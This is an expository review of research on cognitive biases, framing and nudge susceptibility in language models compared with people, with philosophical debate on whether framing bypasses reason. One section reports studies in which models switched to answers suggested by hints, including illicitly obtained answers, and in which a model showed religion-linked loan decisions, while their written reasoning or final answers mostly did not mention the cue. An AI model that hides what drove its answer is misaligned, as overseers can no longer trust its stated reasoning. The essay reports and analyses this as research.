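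As models take over more decisions, their sensitivity to cues that people overlook could have practical consequences. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select each product, and a second model predicted that decision with and without the listing's text. If the text raises the probability given to the actual decision from 50% to 80%, it provides log₂(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits of usable information. After the release of ChatGPT, average usable information rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with people found little or no change in the information they could use.

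This means the model's decisions became easier to predict from the listings, not that it selected more products. The added text could also include relevant details about the products, so the result does not directly measure sensitivity to irrelevant cues.

### Likeness without a shared cause

Psychologists attribute many human biases to limits on attention, time and mental effort. Cherep and colleagues note that models do not share the biological constraints behind these limits. A model that makes the same error as people may have learned it from human writing.

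In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky looked for the stage of training that produces such biases. They took two older open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and finetuned each separately on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated the finetuning with three random seeds and scored every resulting model on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar scores than models with the same instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral finetuned on two shared sets of instruction data showed the same pattern.

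The result suggests that initial training is the main source of the biases, but it doesn't show that biased text is the cause, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, and either difference could affect the scores. Instruction training still mattered, since on the three biases reported in most detail, both models scored close to zero before it and mostly far from zero afterward. This fits the evidence from Cheung and colleagues that omission bias in Llama 3.1 came from chatbot training.

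Models may also answer like people because they have memorized the experiments. Textbooks present the classic questions with the usual human answer and, often, an explanation of the correct one. A model that had learned this material could give either answer without having the bias or working out the solution. Memorization could therefore explain some of the rational answers that Bini and colleagues recorded, and some of the human-like ones.

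Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these explanations by varying whether the prompt named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and whether it used the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. One test was based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which about a third of people repeat a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line.

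When the prompt did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120b never conformed to the group. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83% of trials with the textbook version of the experiment and 39% with the invented version. In some of these trials, it gave the correct answer before giving the group's. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either kind of prompt.

Naming the experiment may have led gpt-oss-120b to reproduce a known result, but the words "conformity experiment" could also have worked as an instruction to conform. Testing a false label would help distinguish these explanations, but Bose did not do this. Even without a label, a model might recognize the textbook version of the experiment from its details.

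The framing effect in gpt-oss-120b also depended on the label, but it was larger with invented content, which is hard to explain by memorized answers alone. Anchors had no effect on the model's estimates of known facts but almost completely determined its estimates of invented quantities, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. The anchor is the only information available about an invented quantity, so using it may be reasonable.

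Describing a bias to a model can also make it stronger. When Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described, the share of rational answers to three questions about gambles fell by 29 points, and the share of human-like answers rose by about 20 points. The researchers attribute this to information overload, but the summary may also have led the models to make the errors it described.

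Rewording a test is another way to check whether models answer like people beyond familiar questions. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models' answers to moral scenarios did not consistently match people's once the scenarios were reworded. Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, tracked people's answers more closely than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini did.

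Randomly generated data can rule out memorized answers altogether. Bini and colleagues showed models charts of numbers produced by the rule

x_t = ρ × x_{t−1} + random shock

where ρ is the share of each value that carries over to the next. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. People tend to overestimate ρ, so they might forecast 25. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made the same error, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the next value almost correctly. For forecasts five steps ahead, the second group overestimated ρ too.

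Because the researchers generated the numbers for the experiment, no model could have memorized the answers. The models could still have learned a general tendency to predict that trends will last, perhaps from people's forecasts. Another result suggests that the cause differs somewhat from the cause in people. Telling the models the form of the rule made their next-step forecasts more biased, whereas it had made no difference to people.

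## Does reasoning before answering protect a model from irrelevant cues?

Reasoning before answering protects models from some irrelevant cues but not others. Reasoning models from 2025 chose between simple gambles almost entirely by average payoff, and the order of the options made little difference. But on business decisions, reasoning did not make models less sensitive to irrelevant cues. Shopping agents that reasoned more were less likely to keep preselected products but slightly more likely to follow customer ratings. This matters for agency because a system that can notice and discount a cue has some capacity to correct itself.

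### Fast and slow thinking as an analogy

Dual-process theories in psychology distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind for the ball's price is 10 cents, but then the two would cost $1.20. Working it out gives 5 cents. According to these theories, biases such as anchoring come from fast thinking, and slow thinking can override them. If a model's written reasoning works like slow thinking, more of it should reduce bias.

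Dual-process theory applies to models only by analogy. A model that writes out intermediate steps does not switch to a second system, because the same network computes every token. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, use the analogy but claim only a similarity in behavior. To check for that similarity, they asked six models to count letters in "raspberry" and in invented words such as "waspbewwy". Accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning off and 99.3% with reasoning set to high.

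The same check showed that turning reasoning off removes much less deliberation from the Claude models than from GPT-5.4-mini. With reasoning off, Claude Haiku 4.5 still spelled out the word in every visible answer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 87%, and both counted correctly every time. GPT-5.4-mini spelled out the word in only 0.4% of its answers and was right 32.6% of the time.

### Choices between gambles

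*Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were widely used, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, seven were open models, and six were intermediate training versions of the open model OLMo 3. All of them chose between the same three pairs of options. One pair was an 80% chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500. In the loss version, the same amounts were losses. The researchers also reversed the order of the options and asked each model every question 10 times.

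The benchmark was an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the better average payoff. The gamble is worth $4,000 on average (80% of $5,000), so this chooser takes it when the amounts are gains and prefers the certain loss when they are losses. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the benchmark at 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for the widely used conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people. The conversational models did not closely match people either, since the highest correlation between any widely used model and people was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

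Reasoning models also made nearly the same choices in either order, while order strongly influenced conversational models. The paper reports the same contrast for gains and losses, and adds that people were much less sensitive to this change than conversational models.

The result for gains and losses needs a different reading from the disease problem. Winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same one. The paper measures consistency as

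frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

where p is the share of choices that go to a given option, such as the gamble. The benchmark chooser always gambles on gains (p = 1) and never on losses (p = 0), and scores 1. But someone who never gambles on gains and always gambles on losses, which is the typical human reversal, also scores 1, as does someone who picks at random. Someone who avoids the gamble in both versions scores 0, although a steady dislike of risk is perfectly coherent.

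A high score is therefore not evidence that people resist framing. The reasoning models' close match to the benchmark is better evidence about those models, because it suggests that they compared the averages in both versions. It doesn't show how they would respond to wording when no calculation settles the answer.

### Stated odds and past payoffs

People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. To create a similar contrast for models, the researchers replaced the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. They call the resulting difference in choices the description-history gap.

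All the widely used models moved away from the benchmark when they saw lists. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for most conversational models. Most of the open reasoning models also changed sharply, so their close match to the benchmark depended partly on having the odds spelled out. People instead moved toward the benchmark.

Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a list of payoffs is different evidence from stated odds. In one pair, the options were a 33% chance of $100 and a 34% chance of $96, worth $33.00 and $32.64 on average. Over 20 draws, the first option's average payoff typically varies by about $10 in either direction, so the list will often favor the option that is worse in the long run, and a model that follows the list has not made a mistake.

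### Which training accounts for the contrast

Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference between conversational and reasoning models. The ordinary instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. Pairs of Qwen3-30B and OLMo-3-7B models showed the same contrast.

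When the odds were stated, the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B already behaved much like the finished model after the first stage of further training, in which a model learns from example answers. The two later stages changed little. The researchers therefore suggest that the first stage may be the main source of the difference. But they note that the conversational version also started from the model produced by that first stage, and it no longer chose in the same way once its training was finished.

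Reasoning models also write out steps when they answer, so these comparisons cannot separate the lasting effect of training from the effect of the steps. Asking conversational models to explain their choices did not settle the question. A one-sentence explanation brought most of them closer to the benchmark, but a mathematical explanation often worked less well. The prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so the models may have chosen before the explanation could affect the choice.

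### Business decisions

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* found that reasoning before answering gave models no protection from irrelevant cues in 30 management scenarios. Each scenario had a plain version and a version with a cue, such as an anchor, a gain or loss frame, or an earlier commitment. The models answered on a 7- or 11-point scale. The experiment covered four model families and compared each reasoning model with the same model without reasoning or with a closely related model.

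The cues shifted answers slightly more in the reasoning models, but chance could explain the difference, which was 3.1% of the length of the scale, or about a third of a point on an 11-point scale. Within each model, using more reasoning tokens did not reliably reduce the shift.

However, the experiment covered only a narrow range of reasoning lengths, so it cannot show what much longer reasoning would do. The prompts allowed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, but at that limit Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 on average and GPT-5.1 used 118. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used roughly 1,300 to 1,600 tokens at every positive limit, and often exceeded the lowest of these limits.

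Both this experiment and the one with gambles included GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so the task probably explains much of the difference in results. A model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble with stated odds, but many management decisions have no comparable calculation.

The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit of reasoning, because it counted every shift between the two versions as susceptibility to a cue. The largest shifts occurred in the five scenarios on loss aversion. According to the paper, someone who maximized the average payoff would shift in the same direction. If so, the two versions differed in a relevant way, and a model could raise its bias score by calculating correctly.

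*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional stories had no clear effect on reasoning models. The stories changed outcomes by −3.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.7 for o3-mini, both well within the range of chance. The paper concludes that reasoning made no difference to how vulnerable models were to such stories.

### Defaults and customer ratings

Halimeh and colleagues ran 3,600 shopping agents in a simulated online grocery store, which the agents operated through a web browser. The agents used six models, with reasoning either off or set to high. Each agent chose one of two products in each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices. A third of the agents saw no nudge, a third found one product in each category already selected, and a third saw one product marked as having the highest customer satisfaction rate in its category. The researchers varied which product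 the nudge favored, so agents that ignored it would choose the favored product half the time.

Across all the models, agents kept the preselected product in 92% of choices with reasoning off and 86% with high reasoning. They chose the top-rated product in 96% and 98%, respectively. High reasoning multiplied the odds of keeping the preselected product by 0.51 and the odds of choosing the top-rated product by 1.71. The latter corresponds to an increase of only about two percentage points, because odds rise steeply near 100%.

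The table gives the estimated share of choices that went to the favored product. The first three models are the larger ones from each company.

| Model | Default, reasoning off | Default, high reasoning | Rating, reasoning off | Rating, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
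| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

High reasoning weakened the default's effect mainly in the larger models. It multiplied their odds of keeping the preselected product by 0.39, compared with 0.77 for the smaller models. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, the default no longer had any visible effect. The increase in following ratings came from the smaller models, whose odds of doing so rose by a factor of 2.09. The larger models had almost no room to increase because they already chose the top-rated product nearly every time.

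These differences by size are tentative, because Halimeh and colleagues had not predicted them and each group had only three models. The small changes in the Claude models are also weak evidence that reasoning makes no difference, since those models deliberate in their visible answers even with reasoning off.

### Bias or response to evidence?

Halimeh and colleagues treat both effects as susceptibility to nudges, and conclude that reasoning redirects outside influence without removing it. But a customer satisfaction rate is evidence about quality. The agents were told to choose their preferred products for a meal with friends, and a person given those instructions would have good reason to buy the better-rated tomatoes. Preselection is weaker evidence, since it is at most an implicit recommendation from the store. On this reading, high reasoning led agents to give more weight to the satisfaction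 rate, which was the better reason for choosing a product, and less to the preselection.

The experiment cannot establish that interpretation, because the ratings always looked equally credible. The researchers assigned them without regard to quality, but the agents could not know this. A follow-up could attribute the rating to only three customers, or state that the store places the label at random. An agent weighing evidence would then follow the label less often. If high reasoning still made agents more likely to follow a random label, that would be a bias.

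### When reasoning reinforces an assumption

Reasoning can also make a model rely more on assumptions about what a problem is. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each player serves one year in prison if both cooperate and three years if both defect. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves five years.

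Ong then swapped the consequences of the two moves, so that "defect" did what "cooperate" had done. A player who cooperates in the usual version and follows the payoffs should now choose "defect". Ong tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, with and without an instruction to think step by step, and recorded their first move in a repeated game 20 times per condition.

When the prompt named the game, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo always chose "cooperate", regardless of the payoffs. When the prompt omitted the name but kept the prisoners and the names of the moves, GPT-4o switched to "defect" in 70% of runs if it answered directly, but in only 35% if it wrote out its reasoning first. Mistral-Nemo hardly adapted in either case. In the reasoning Ong examined, GPT-4o recognized the game and misstated some of the new payoffs.

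Writing out steps helped GPT-4o when Ong called the moves X and Y and replaced prison terms with money. When the consequences of the two moves were swapped, GPT-4o chose the one that now had the consequences of cooperating. It did so in all 20 runs with steps and in 70% of runs without them. The same instruction to reason therefore hurt when the wording evoked a familiar problem and helped when it did not.

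The comparison is small (35% and 70% are 7 and 14 of 20 runs), and neither model was trained as a reasoning model. Still, the result resembles one from Lee and colleagues, in which imagining the opposite default made models favor inaction more often. It contrasts with the price negotiations, where a reasoning model resisted a high opening price after a warning that identified the tactic. Ong's prompts included no warning that the familiar strategy might not apply.

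### Whether written reasoning mentions the cue

If a model corrects for a cue by reasoning about it, the written steps should mention the cue at least sometimes. Researchers have mostly studied the opposite case, where a cue has changed the answer, and checked whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

In early experiments described in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or few-shot examples whose correct answers followed a pattern of positions. These features changed models' answers, but the models' written explanations did not mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with hints that pointed to an answer. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *From Decorative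 to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a lower rate for the same work, less than 20%.

Young extended the test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared once without a hint and once with each of six hints toward the same wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. It did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the hint:

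- A claim that the model had given this answer before: 35.5%
- A Stanford professor's opinion: 53.9%
- An answer key in the question's metadata: 69.9%
- A note about the answer the automatic grader expected: 77.7%
- An answer obtained through unauthorized access: 79.4%

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. A second method, which counted certain keywords as acknowledgment, gave 97.3% for the professor's opinion instead of 53.9%. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different version of the model and different judging may all have contributed to the gap.

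Most of the hints were also relevant to the answer. An expert's opinion is evidence, and so is an answer key, even if using the key would be cheating. The sixth hint was closer to an irrelevant cue, because it only moved the wrong answer to position A. It led to a switch in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%, compared with 54% for the hint that gave an answer obtained through unauthorized access. Young left the sixth hint out of the acknowledgment rates.

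People who read only the final answer would learn much less about these influences. In a rougher keyword check, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

A model's reasoning can also leave out the cue in more realistic decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, changed single details in applications for jobs, loans and university places. Two of the loan applications had the same finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, the reasoning cited religion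 in only 12.4% of cases.

When religion did influence a decision, the model probably acknowledged it more often than the 12.4% figure suggests. The model responded only once to each version of an application, so some decisions would have changed by chance, with no influence of religion to report. But chance cannot explain the consistent advantage for one group, which was rarely mentioned in the reasoning.

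Other evidence suggests that the written steps may not be what changes the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with matching answers, except in GPT-4o, whose reasoning did change with its answer. Similar reasoning can still differ in one decisive sentence, so editing the steps is a more direct test. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task. Where the answer hardly depends on the written steps, noticing a cue in those steps would do little to correct the answer.

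## Do people's own framing effects show that their reason is bypassed?

A framing effect does not by itself show that the wording bypassed a person's reason. A speaker's choice of words often carries information, and the person may have no settled preference for the wording to change. But the philosophers who defend people's rationality on these grounds have mostly shown only that responding to such cues could be reasonable. Experiments testing whether people actually respond because of the information in the wording have had mixed results.

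### Ballot order and the case for bypassing

Candidates listed first on a ballot gain a small advantage. Election officials usually list the names alphabetically or draw lots, so a candidate's position doesn't indicate quality. In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), the philosopher John Doris argued that influences like this threaten agency, by which he means acting in a way that expresses one's own values. By his test, a cause of someone's behavior defeats their agency if they would not recognize it as a reason for what they did, had they known about it at the time. Few voters would accept a name's position as a reason to vote for someone, so by this test a voter swayed by position did not exercise agency.

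Australians must vote and must number every candidate in order of preference. Some simply number the list from top to bottom, which is called a donkey vote. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy cites an estimate that donkey votes make up 0.7% of the total, enough to decide some seats. If these voters would otherwise have split evenly between two candidates, their donkey votes widen the gap between the two by 0.7 percentage points.

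However, a donkey vote is not a clear case of bypassed reason. Some of these voters don't care who wins or object to compulsory voting, and numbering from the top is the quickest way to finish. The order doesn't override their opinion of the candidates, because they have none. Doris's argument applies better to voters who think slightly more highly of a candidate because the name comes first, but who would explain their choice differently if asked. The 0.7% figure does not distinguish between the two groups.

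The argument also doesn't depend on the size of this one effect. Shop shelves, forms and menus all present options in some order, so if cues like these defeat agency, people exercise it less often than they think. Many supporters and many critics of nudging accept that such cues bypass reason. The supporters argue that people will be subject to them anyway, so it is better to arrange them in people's interests. The critics object to bypassing people's reason on purpose.

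Levy rejects the premise and also objects that Doris's test relies on people's opinions about their own reasons, which can be wrong. Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, discusses a case in which better candidates tend to come first on the ballot, but voters don't know this. Choosing the first name would then be a fairly reliable way to find a good candidate. Parmer still denies that it would be a good rule for these voters to reason with, because they would see no connection between a candidate's position and merits. A process can therefore lead to good choices without engaging the person's own view of the reasons.

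### What a choice of words can reveal

One reply to the charge that framing effects bypass reason is that many supposedly irrelevant cues carry information. "The glass is half full" and "the glass is half empty" are logically equivalent, because if one is true, the other must be too. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that a framing effect is irrational only if the descriptions are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

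An invented example shows how a listener might learn something. Suppose speakers call a glass "half full" 70% of the time if it was empty before, and 30% of the time if it was full before. Otherwise they call it "half empty". If a listener thinks that both histories are equally likely and then hears "half full", Bayes' rule gives

P(was empty | "half full") = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

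Hearing "half empty" would instead lower the probability that the glass had been empty to 30%. Both statements describe the same amount of water, but the speaker's choice between them is evidence about whether the glass had been full or empty. How much the listener should learn from that choice depends on what they already know. If they were 90% sure that the glass had been full, hearing "half full" would raise the probability that it had been empty from 10% to only about 21%.

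Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, state the argument generally. If speakers are more likely to use description A when some condition holds than when it doesn't, then hearing A should make a listener more confident that the condition holds than hearing B would. If the condition matters to the listener's decision, a rational listener may respond differently to A and B.

Their experiments suggest that speakers do choose their words this way. People rolled a die six times and described the result. The die had either one black side and five white sides or the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice, so even the rarer color could come up often. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of people described the result by the number of blacks if the die had one black side, compared with 36% if it had five. People tended to mention the color that had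 come up more often than expected, which was black when the die had only one black side.

Listeners seem to know this habit. In another experiment, researchers gave people a full cup of water and an empty one. They asked them to pour water from one to the other, then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Both cups now held the same amount, but people were more likely to choose the one that had started full when asked for a half-empty cup. Follow-up questionnaires showed that they had not guessed what the experiment was about, so people can apparently pick up this information without trying.

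A description can also reveal the speaker's opinion. In an earlier experiment, people gave a research team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 of the 50 had failed. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, point out that speakers are more likely to mention a team's successes if they think well of it. Sher and McKenzie had shown this by asking people to describe a team that was either impressive or terrible, with the same success rate in both cases. A manager who hears about the successes therefore has some evidence that the speaker thinks well of the team.

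Experiments from 2017 that McKenzie and colleagues review provide more direct evidence that such inferences cause framing effects. One group read about a basketball player who either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and rated the player as more valuable in the first case. A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Their estimates were lower when the description mentioned shots made, which would make this player look better by comparison. A third group read both figures, 40% made and 60% missed, along with one of the second group's estimates. Their ratings showed a similar difference depending on which description had led to the estimate they saw, so the inference alone was enough to reproduce the effect.

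The effect was also much smaller in people who knew a lot about basketball, who presumably had less need to guess what was typical. This fits the Bayesian example, in which a listener who already knows the glass's history learns little from the description. The wording of a medical treatment's results affected these people as much as it affected everyone else, so they were not immune to framing in general.

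The case is weaker for choices between a safe option and a gamble, such as the disease problem, because both options are worded as gains or both as losses. The usual reversal would be justified only if the choice of gain wording were evidence for the safe option over the gamble. In one preliminary study, Sher and McKenzie gave people full descriptions of both options in the disease problem, asked which they preferred, and then asked them to describe the options to a committee. Among those who preferred the safe option, 81% described that option in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% among those who preferred the gamble. But people in both groups usually mentioned both lives saved and deaths when describing the gamble, so their descriptions did not match the wording of the original problem. McKenzie and colleagues say that the relevance of leaked information to such problems is not well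 established.

### Order, defaults and frames as advice

Levy applies a similar argument to nudges in general. He defines a reasoning mechanism as one whose function is to respond appropriately to reasons. Recommendations can be reasons. We don't consider a diner irrational for following a waiter's advice, even if the diner would have ordered something else without it. People also tend to take a prominent or preselected option as an implicit recommendation. On this account, the mechanisms that respond to order, defaults and frames are reasoning mechanisms, even when the person doesn't notice them.

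On this account, a voter influenced by a randomly ordered ballot is responding to a recommendation that nobody made. Levy argues that a mechanism whose function is to respond to reasons can still misfire in such a case. A convincing lie also produces a false belief, but it does so through people's reasoning. Similarly, he argues that a default chosen to exploit people usually undermines their autonomy by giving them a bad reason, without bypassing their reasoning.

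One of Levy's examples comes from a study of lung specialists. After reading a description of a patient, 54% said they would order a scan. When other specialists read that a colleague had ordered the scan but it had not yet been done, 29% canceled it, so 71% let it go ahead. The researchers regarded the difference as a bias, because only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs. One could test his explanation by telling the specialists that a computer error had placed the order. If about 71% still let the scan go ahead, respect for a colleague's judgment could not explain the difference.

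People rely more on defaults when they are tired or busy. Levy argues that this can be reasonable even if it looks like mental laziness, because it makes sense to give more weight to advice when one is temporarily less able to judge a question. A traveler who can read a map well might follow a stranger's directions after a sleepless night.

Critics also argue that automatic processes are too inflexible to count as reasoning. A visual illusion, for example, persists after a person has measured the lines and knows they are equal. Levy answers that deliberate reasoning can be just as inflexible. Someone can fail to find a flaw in an argument that the external world may not exist, yet still know that its conclusion is false. In both cases, the person can refuse to act on the misleading impression. Levy adds that people routinely ignore nudges when they have good reason to, and that ballot order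 strongly affects only voters with little information.

That pattern is weak evidence, because a slight, unreasoned pull toward the first name would also matter most to voters with no strong preference. A better test would tell these voters that officials drew the order by lot. If voters treat the first position as a recommendation, knowing this should remove most of the effect, while an unreasoned pull could continue.

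Parmer sympathizes with Levy's argument but objects that it relies on calling every bad response a misfire. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is not a good reason to buy cigarettes. Levy can say that the advertisement makes a reasoning mechanism misfire, but he needs an independent account of how that mechanism normally works. Psychologists often describe it as fast, effortless and typically unconscious, but this lists its symptoms without explaining what it is. Without an independent account, it is hard to see what evidence could show that a mechanism is not a reasoning mechanism.

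### Good procedures for limited minds

Another defense, which doesn't depend on what cues communicate, holds that quick procedures can be rational for people with limited time, memory and knowledge. In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas describes a version by the philosopher Andreas Schmidt, who calls it an ecological account of rationality. On this account, a person's way of deciding is rational in a type of environment to the extent that it reliably helps them achieve their ends there, given their psychology. A rational way of deciding can therefore be automatic and can ignore relevant information.

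This account separates the complaint that nudges use irrational processes from the complaint that they make people less rational. Suppose cafeteria staff put the healthiest food at eye level, where people are more likely to choose it. Taking what is easy to see may be a sensible habit in places where people usually put useful things within view. If most customers want to stay healthy, the new arrangement also helps the habit serve their goals. Schmidt concludes that such a nudge can make people more rational by fitting the environment to the way they decide.

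Parmer defends the related view that a rule of reasoning is good for a person only if they can use it in their situation. Nobody has the time or memory to weigh every relevant fact before choosing lunch. A common shortcut is to look through the options in order and take the first that is good enough. This produces order effects because it favors early options, but each choice still depends on whether the option meets the person's own standards. Another shortcut is to count the points for and against each option and choose the one with the best total. When there are many features that tend to go together, these counts can predict the quality of options better than multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates a separate weight for each feature.

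Voters who look for a good enough candidate could produce a ballot order effect in the same way. They may read down the list, trying to recall a reason to support each candidate, and get tired before they reach the end. Candidates near the top would then get more votes even though no voter treated position on the ballot as a reason. Doris's test has no clear result for such a voter, because the candidate's position on the ballot helped cause the vote, but so did a consideration the voter accepts as a reason.

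A similar trade-off between accuracy and effort could explain some anchoring. Suppose a person starts from a number 64 units away from the estimate they would reach with unlimited thought. Each step of thinking halves the remaining distance but takes effort that they consider worth 5 units of accuracy. The first three steps are worthwhile because they reduce the distance by 32, 16 and 8 units. A fourth would reduce it by only 4, so the person should stop with an estimate 8 units too close to the starting number. Someone who starts 64 units away on the other side should also stop 8 units short. The two starting numbers differ by 128 units and the two estimates by 16, so the anchoring index is 0.125.

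In this example, some anchoring results from a sensible decision to stop thinking. But the calculation takes the starting number as given, so it doesn't explain why anyone would start from the result of a wheel of fortune instead of something they know about the subject. At most, it justifies how people adjust from an anchor once they have one.

Parmer's second condition is that people must be able to set a rule aside when they see a better way to reason. Believing experts is usually sensible, for example, but not when an expert on smoking is paid by a tobacco company. Keeping a default may also be sensible for someone who knows too little to choose. An employee who keeps the default pension contribution for this reason is using the rule flexibly if they change it after learning that it is too low, but not if they keep it anyway. Two people can therefore respond to a default in the same way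 at first, even if only one of them would change it when given a reason.

### Choices without one right answer

Even if a description carries no information, a framing effect proves that someone chose badly only if one of the options was better for them. McKenzie and colleagues argue that people's values are often too imprecise to determine which option is better. Suppose someone looking for an apartment weights a point for location between two and three times as heavily as a point for size. The table shows the total scores of three apartments at each end of that range.

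| Apartment | Location | Size | Total if location counts double | Total if location counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Y | 4 | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| Z | 4 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 19.5 |

X is better than Y whether location counts double or triple. But Z is better than X if location counts double, and worse if it counts triple. The person's values don't determine which of X and Z is better, so the person can choose X after one description and Z after another without making a mistake either time.

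This is different from thinking that X and Z are exactly equal, because then any small improvement to Z would make it the better choice. But raising Z's size score to 7.6 changes its totals to 15.6 and 19.6, which still leaves the two unranked. McKenzie and colleagues argue that no theory of rational choice can require people to define their values more precisely than this, so some framing effects are compatible with full rationality.

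Values can also conflict. In *Rational framing effects* (2022), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that framing effects in such cases can be correct and appropriate by the standards of good reasoning, which is a stronger claim than that rationality permits them. His example is Shakespeare's Macbeth, who prefers doing his duty to murdering the king, but prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty. Macbeth knows that taking the throne and murdering the king are the same act, and an ordinary ranking cannot place that act both below and above doing his duty. Bermúdez answers that each description draws attention to a different reason, and that both reasons are real to Macbeth.

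On this view, people can use framing deliberately to reason better. Someone trying to save money might resist a purchase by thinking of it as a delay to a long-term goal. To resolve a dispute, people may need to see the same act as each side describes it. People who do this are using their reason, because they compare descriptions and ask what each leaves out. But Bermúdez does not extend this defense to every framing effect. He describes the disease problem as a simpler case in which the wording prompts a response.

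Imprecise or conflicting values also do not excuse every combination of choices. Kahneman and Tversky showed this with pairs of gambles like the following, which uses smaller amounts:

- A certain gain of $24, or a 25% chance of winning $100
- A certain loss of $75, or a 75% chance of losing $100

People often take the safe option when choosing between gains and the gamble when choosing between losses. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of ending up $24 ahead and a 75% chance of ending up $76 behind. The opposite choices give the same chances of ending up $25 ahead and $75 behind, which is $1 better in either case. Someone who makes the usual pair of choices has therefore made a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk. McKenzie and colleagues accept this but doubt that such carefully constructed pairs are common outside the laboratory.

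People's own views of framing effects matter too, since Doris's test depends on what they would accept as a reason. Kahneman wrote that people who show these effects wish their minds could avoid them. Two experiments from 1993 only partly support this claim. Of the people who had shown a framing effect on the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in the other later said that both versions should get the same answer.

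McKenzie and colleagues asked people about a doctor who could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart showed that the figures were equivalent. Just over half of the participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording. Reading arguments for or against this view made no significant difference.

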